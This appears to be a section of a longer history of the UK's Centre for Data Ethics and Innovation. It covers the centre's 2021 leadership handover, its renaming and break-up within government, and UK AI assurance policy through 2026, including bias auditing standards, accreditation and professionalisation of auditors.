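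By January 2021 the centre's future was under review. DCMS had hired consultants to advise on its role, and stakeholders surveyed rated its work well but were unsure of its status. Some members still wanted a statutory body, perhaps answerable to Parliament. Buckley told them that ministers would settle budgets in the spring and that the members' terms would end in May. DCMS would run the appointment of a new board, with input from the centre. He then asked his staff to report on their partnerships and some early work on AI assurance, according to the centre's minutes.

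## AI assurance, the 2021 handover and later work

AI assurance means testing, auditing, certification and similar checks that give others evidence about whether to trust an AI system. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation compared AI assurance with accountancy in its two-year review, and the comparison explains much of what the centre and its successors have tried to build.

### How assurance works

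A company's directors prepare its accounts, and in a financial audit an independent firm checks them against accounting standards. Shareholders and lenders can rely on the audited accounts without going through the company's books themselves, partly because professional bodies decide who is qualified to audit and a regulator can fine a firm for poor work.

AI assurance applies the same arrangement to software. Suppose an employer is considering a program that ranks job applicants, and the seller says it treats men and women fairly. An outside firm examines the model, the data and the way recruiters use the rankings, compares its findings with a standard, and writes a report. The employer relies on that report, and a regulator, the recruiters and the applicants may rely on it too. BSI, the UK's national standards body, sells a service of this kind. According to DSIT's *Trusted third-party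 AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the service measures bias using methods from an international standard, ISO/IEC 24027.

Oversight of the organisations that check AI systems is less developed. The UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) assesses whether organisations that test and certify things are competent and impartial. In 2025 it was piloting accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. Such a certificate is evidence that a company has sound procedures, but the company could follow all of them and still produce an unfair model.

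The choice of standard can also decide the result. The hiring model in the earlier example had no data on applicants' sex but still rejected four times as many women as men. An auditor whose standard required only that the model not use applicants' sex would pass it, while an auditor who compared rejection rates probably would not. Both would have done the job properly, but an employer who knew only that the model had passed an audit could not tell which standard the auditor had used. AI has far fewer detailed rules on what counts as fair than accounting has on matters such as when a sale counts as income.

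### How assurance entered the centre's programme

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation came to AI assurance through its bias review, which called for industry standards and professional services to help organisations use algorithms fairly. On 20 May 2021 Buckley's staff showed the board a programme with three themes: data sharing, responsible innovation in the public sector, and AI assurance. Members welcomed the programme, and the minutes record advice on attracting commissions and keeping good relations across Whitehall, but no debate about assurance.

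The board had more discussion about the AI law that the European Commission had just proposed. Members said that the EU's approach would set the international standard, and that the UK should be realistic about acting as a broker between the EU and the US. This was much more modest than Buckley's hope in 2019 that Britain could set a standard for the world. Assurance suited this view quite well, since British firms could sell checks for compliance with rules written elsewhere.

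The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation gave its reasons in its two-year review, published on 5 July 2021. There was no consensus on how to judge whether an AI system was fair or safe, and organisations often lacked consistent information about how their systems performed. Companies had started to sell assurance, but the market was fragmented. The centre argued that agreed standards would lower the regulatory and reputational risks of using AI, making firms more confident about adopting it. It also expected assurance to become a significant industry, and thought Britain's strengths in research, law and professional services would help the country lead.

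This was a more practical form of the 2019 argument about trust. A good test report gives a buyer a reason to trust the product, which advertising or a public education campaign may not do.

The centre promised a roadmap describing the existing market and how it should develop. To prepare it, staff studied assurance in other industries, the maturity of the tools for AI and the role of standards. The centre did its first work on assurance and made the subject a priority under Buckley, but it published the roadmap in December 2021, under his successor.

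### The handover

DCMS had advertised an enlarged version of Buckley's job in February 2021. Civil Service World's *DCMS upgrades Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation role* (2021) reported that the department had raised the post to Senior Civil Service level two, the grade of director, because the centre's role had expanded. The salary was £93,000 to £115,000. The contract was for only 18 months, with an option to extend it, perhaps because DCMS did not want to commit itself while the centre's future was under review.

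Buckley was still executive director on 20 May, according to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's agenda. At that day's meeting, the chair, Roger Taylor, thanked him for his work establishing the centre and welcomed his successor, Felicity Burch. Burch was due to start in August, and the deputy director, Jessica Smith, agreed to cover the role until then. Buckley therefore seems to have left between late May and August. The minutes give no reason for his departure.

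Burch came from the Confederation of British Industry, the employers' organisation, where she was director of innovation and digital. She had worked there on consumer trust in data and the ethical use of AI, according to City AM's *Government’s data ethics centre poaches CBI digital director as new lead*. Taylor's term and those of the first board ended in July, so almost all of the centre's leadership changed in one summer.

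The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation grew from three staff in 2018 to 46 in 2021. Its annual budget rose 80%, from £2.5 million in 2019/20 to £4.5 million in 2021/22, and by the 2021 handover it had published 12 reports. Its public-sector partners included Police Scotland and the Ministry of Defence, and it was helping the ministry write ethical principles for military AI. Buckley can take some credit for building an organisation that could do this much work. But the 2019 strategy proposed judging the centre by whether others took up its advice, which staff numbers and report counts don't measure.

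The only known source for Buckley's consultancy is the Centre for Science and Policy's profile of him. The profile was still online in August 2026 but may be a couple of years old, because it refers to the CDEI's successor by a name that DSIT used only from February 2024 to January 2025. It lists no clients, and no published commission or report from the consultancy has been found. No known source connects Buckley with assurance work after he left the CDEI.

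### What became of the centre

The board had wanted a statutory footing for the centre since 2019. At the May 2021 meeting, Buckley described changes to how the centre worked, including a closer relationship with DCMS. The centre's minutes do not show whose idea this was. They refer to the next board as an "advisory board" whose role ministers were still considering. The centre never gained a statutory footing, and the advisory board closed on 9 September 2023.

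In February 2024 the government renamed the centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. By then it was a directorate of DSIT, the technology department created a year earlier. DSIT said in *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* that the new name more accurately described a team that developed tools for adopting AI responsibly. In *This is not a drill*, the law firm Slaughter and May thought the name was arguably a sign of a more balanced policy that gave more weight to safety. That reading is generous, because the change replaced "ethics" with "adoption" and the official explanation doesn't support it.

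The unit lasted less than a year under its new name. In January 2025 DSIT divided it between three teams, according to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025). Its work with public bodies, including on algorithmic transparency, went to an expanded GDS. Assurance went to a new AI Opportunities Unit, and research on public attitudes to a team working on digital inclusion. A minister described the same arrangement in an October 2025 answer, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Innovation* (2025).

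DSIT did this so that specialists would sit close to the people promoting AI and digital technology. The approach had some merit, as the centre's partnerships had, but it left no single body to publish advice that the department might not want to hear.

If an Act of Parliament had given the centre a legal basis, ministers would have had to make the case for abolishing it to Parliament, though Parliament could still have repealed the Act. Without that legal basis, ministers could close the board and split up the staff on their own authority.

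In its farewell post, the unit promised a Responsible AI Advisory Panel at the Government Digital Service (GDS). The panel now exists, but it is much weaker than the centre's original board, whose recommendations ministers had to answer. In GDS's *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026), the panel said it "is not a governance body" and could not give assurance that public bodies were using AI responsibly. It plans to publish an independent report at the end of its first term.

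Someone may still need to provide that assurance. The Public Accounts Committee said in *Use of AI in government* (2025) that DSIT had to do more to show that its own checks on high-risk AI were robust.

In July 2026 the government abolished DSIT as well. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, moved to the Cabinet Office. GDS went to an enlarged DCMS, so some of the centre's former work may have returned to the department that founded it. The announcement did not mention the assurance team. MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026) reported in September that it was still undecided which departments would take a few policy areas. The business department was keeping the parts of AI policy concerned with growth and innovation,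 so assurance could plausibly fit there.

### Assurance policy in 2025 and 2026

The policy outlived both the centre and DSIT. DSIT's September 2025 roadmap concentrated on third-party assurance, in which an outside firm does the checking. DSIT estimated that the whole UK assurance market had 524 companies and contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024, and that this contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removed barriers to using AI. That would require growth of about 30% a year. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) gives the date as 2030, but this appears to be a mistake, and would require growth of over 60% a year.

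DSIT said the quality of what these companies sell was unclear. No UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance. DSIT also cited a World Privacy Forum report which found that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. A bad audit could be worse than none, because it would give people unwarranted confidence in a system.

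The department considered three remedies:

- It could support professional certification or registration for the people who do assurance work.
- It could support certification of their methods, such as a particular way of auditing for bias.
- It could rely on accreditation of assurance firms, probably through UKAS.

It chose to start with people because certifying methods would be expensive for small firms and slow (a comparable cyber security scheme takes six months to a year), and might imply agreement on best practice that does not exist. Accrediting firms would work better once there were more standards to hold them to.

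These objections are fair, but the lack of standards is a problem for professional qualifications too. Two well-qualified auditors could still disagree about the hiring model, because each could choose a different test of fairness. The shortage of skilled people is a better reason to start with them. Assurance firms told DSIT that they struggled to find staff who understood machine learning, law and governance. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that auditors also needed to judge an AI system's effects on society, and that firms mostly trained them in-house because outside courses were expensive and of little practical use.

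In June 2026 an AI Assurance Consortium chaired by BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, began work on the profession with DSIT's support. Its tasks for the first year are a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a list of the information that assurance firms need from their clients. A certification scheme may follow, probably for auditors first. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) welcomed the launch and described demand as "real and growing", with investors, insurers and procurement teams starting to ask for evidence of assurance. techUK represents technology companies and leads the consortium's industry group, so it has an interest in the scheme's success. DSIT was less confident, at least about new techniques, and wrote that market incentives to invest in them were weak. It promised an £11 million fund for methods of assuring highly capable AI,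 with a first round in spring 2026.

Access to information may be the hardest problem. An auditor might need a model's training data, its parameters or records of how staff supervise it, and the company that owns them can refuse, sometimes for good reasons such as protecting trade secrets or personal data. DSIT pointed to secure environments in which an auditor can examine a system without taking anything away, which the AI Security Institute has piloted with the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. DSIT also proposed guidelines on what companies should share. These measures would help a company that wants a proper audit but wouldn't do much about one that has something to hide, a limit the centre's bias review had also faced.

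Even the AI Security Institute depends on goodwill, because it has no legal power to make companies hand over their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked leading AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them, and the institute waited 17 days to regain access.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to take on a wider role in British assurance. Its free testing software, Inspect, could become a common tool for the industry and make it cheaper to start an assurance firm. The institute could also help set requirements for firms that check AI in critical infrastructure, and UKAS could then approve the firms that met them. DSIT judged in 2025 that the market was too immature for general accreditation, but a narrow scheme for, say, power stations would partly avoid that objection because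 the auditors would all be doing similar work. The government would first have to widen the remit of the institute, whose technical staff are already in demand for testing new models.

In October 2026 ministers also promised to support AI verification, the checking of companies' claims about how they developed and tested their systems. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said details would follow in the coming months.
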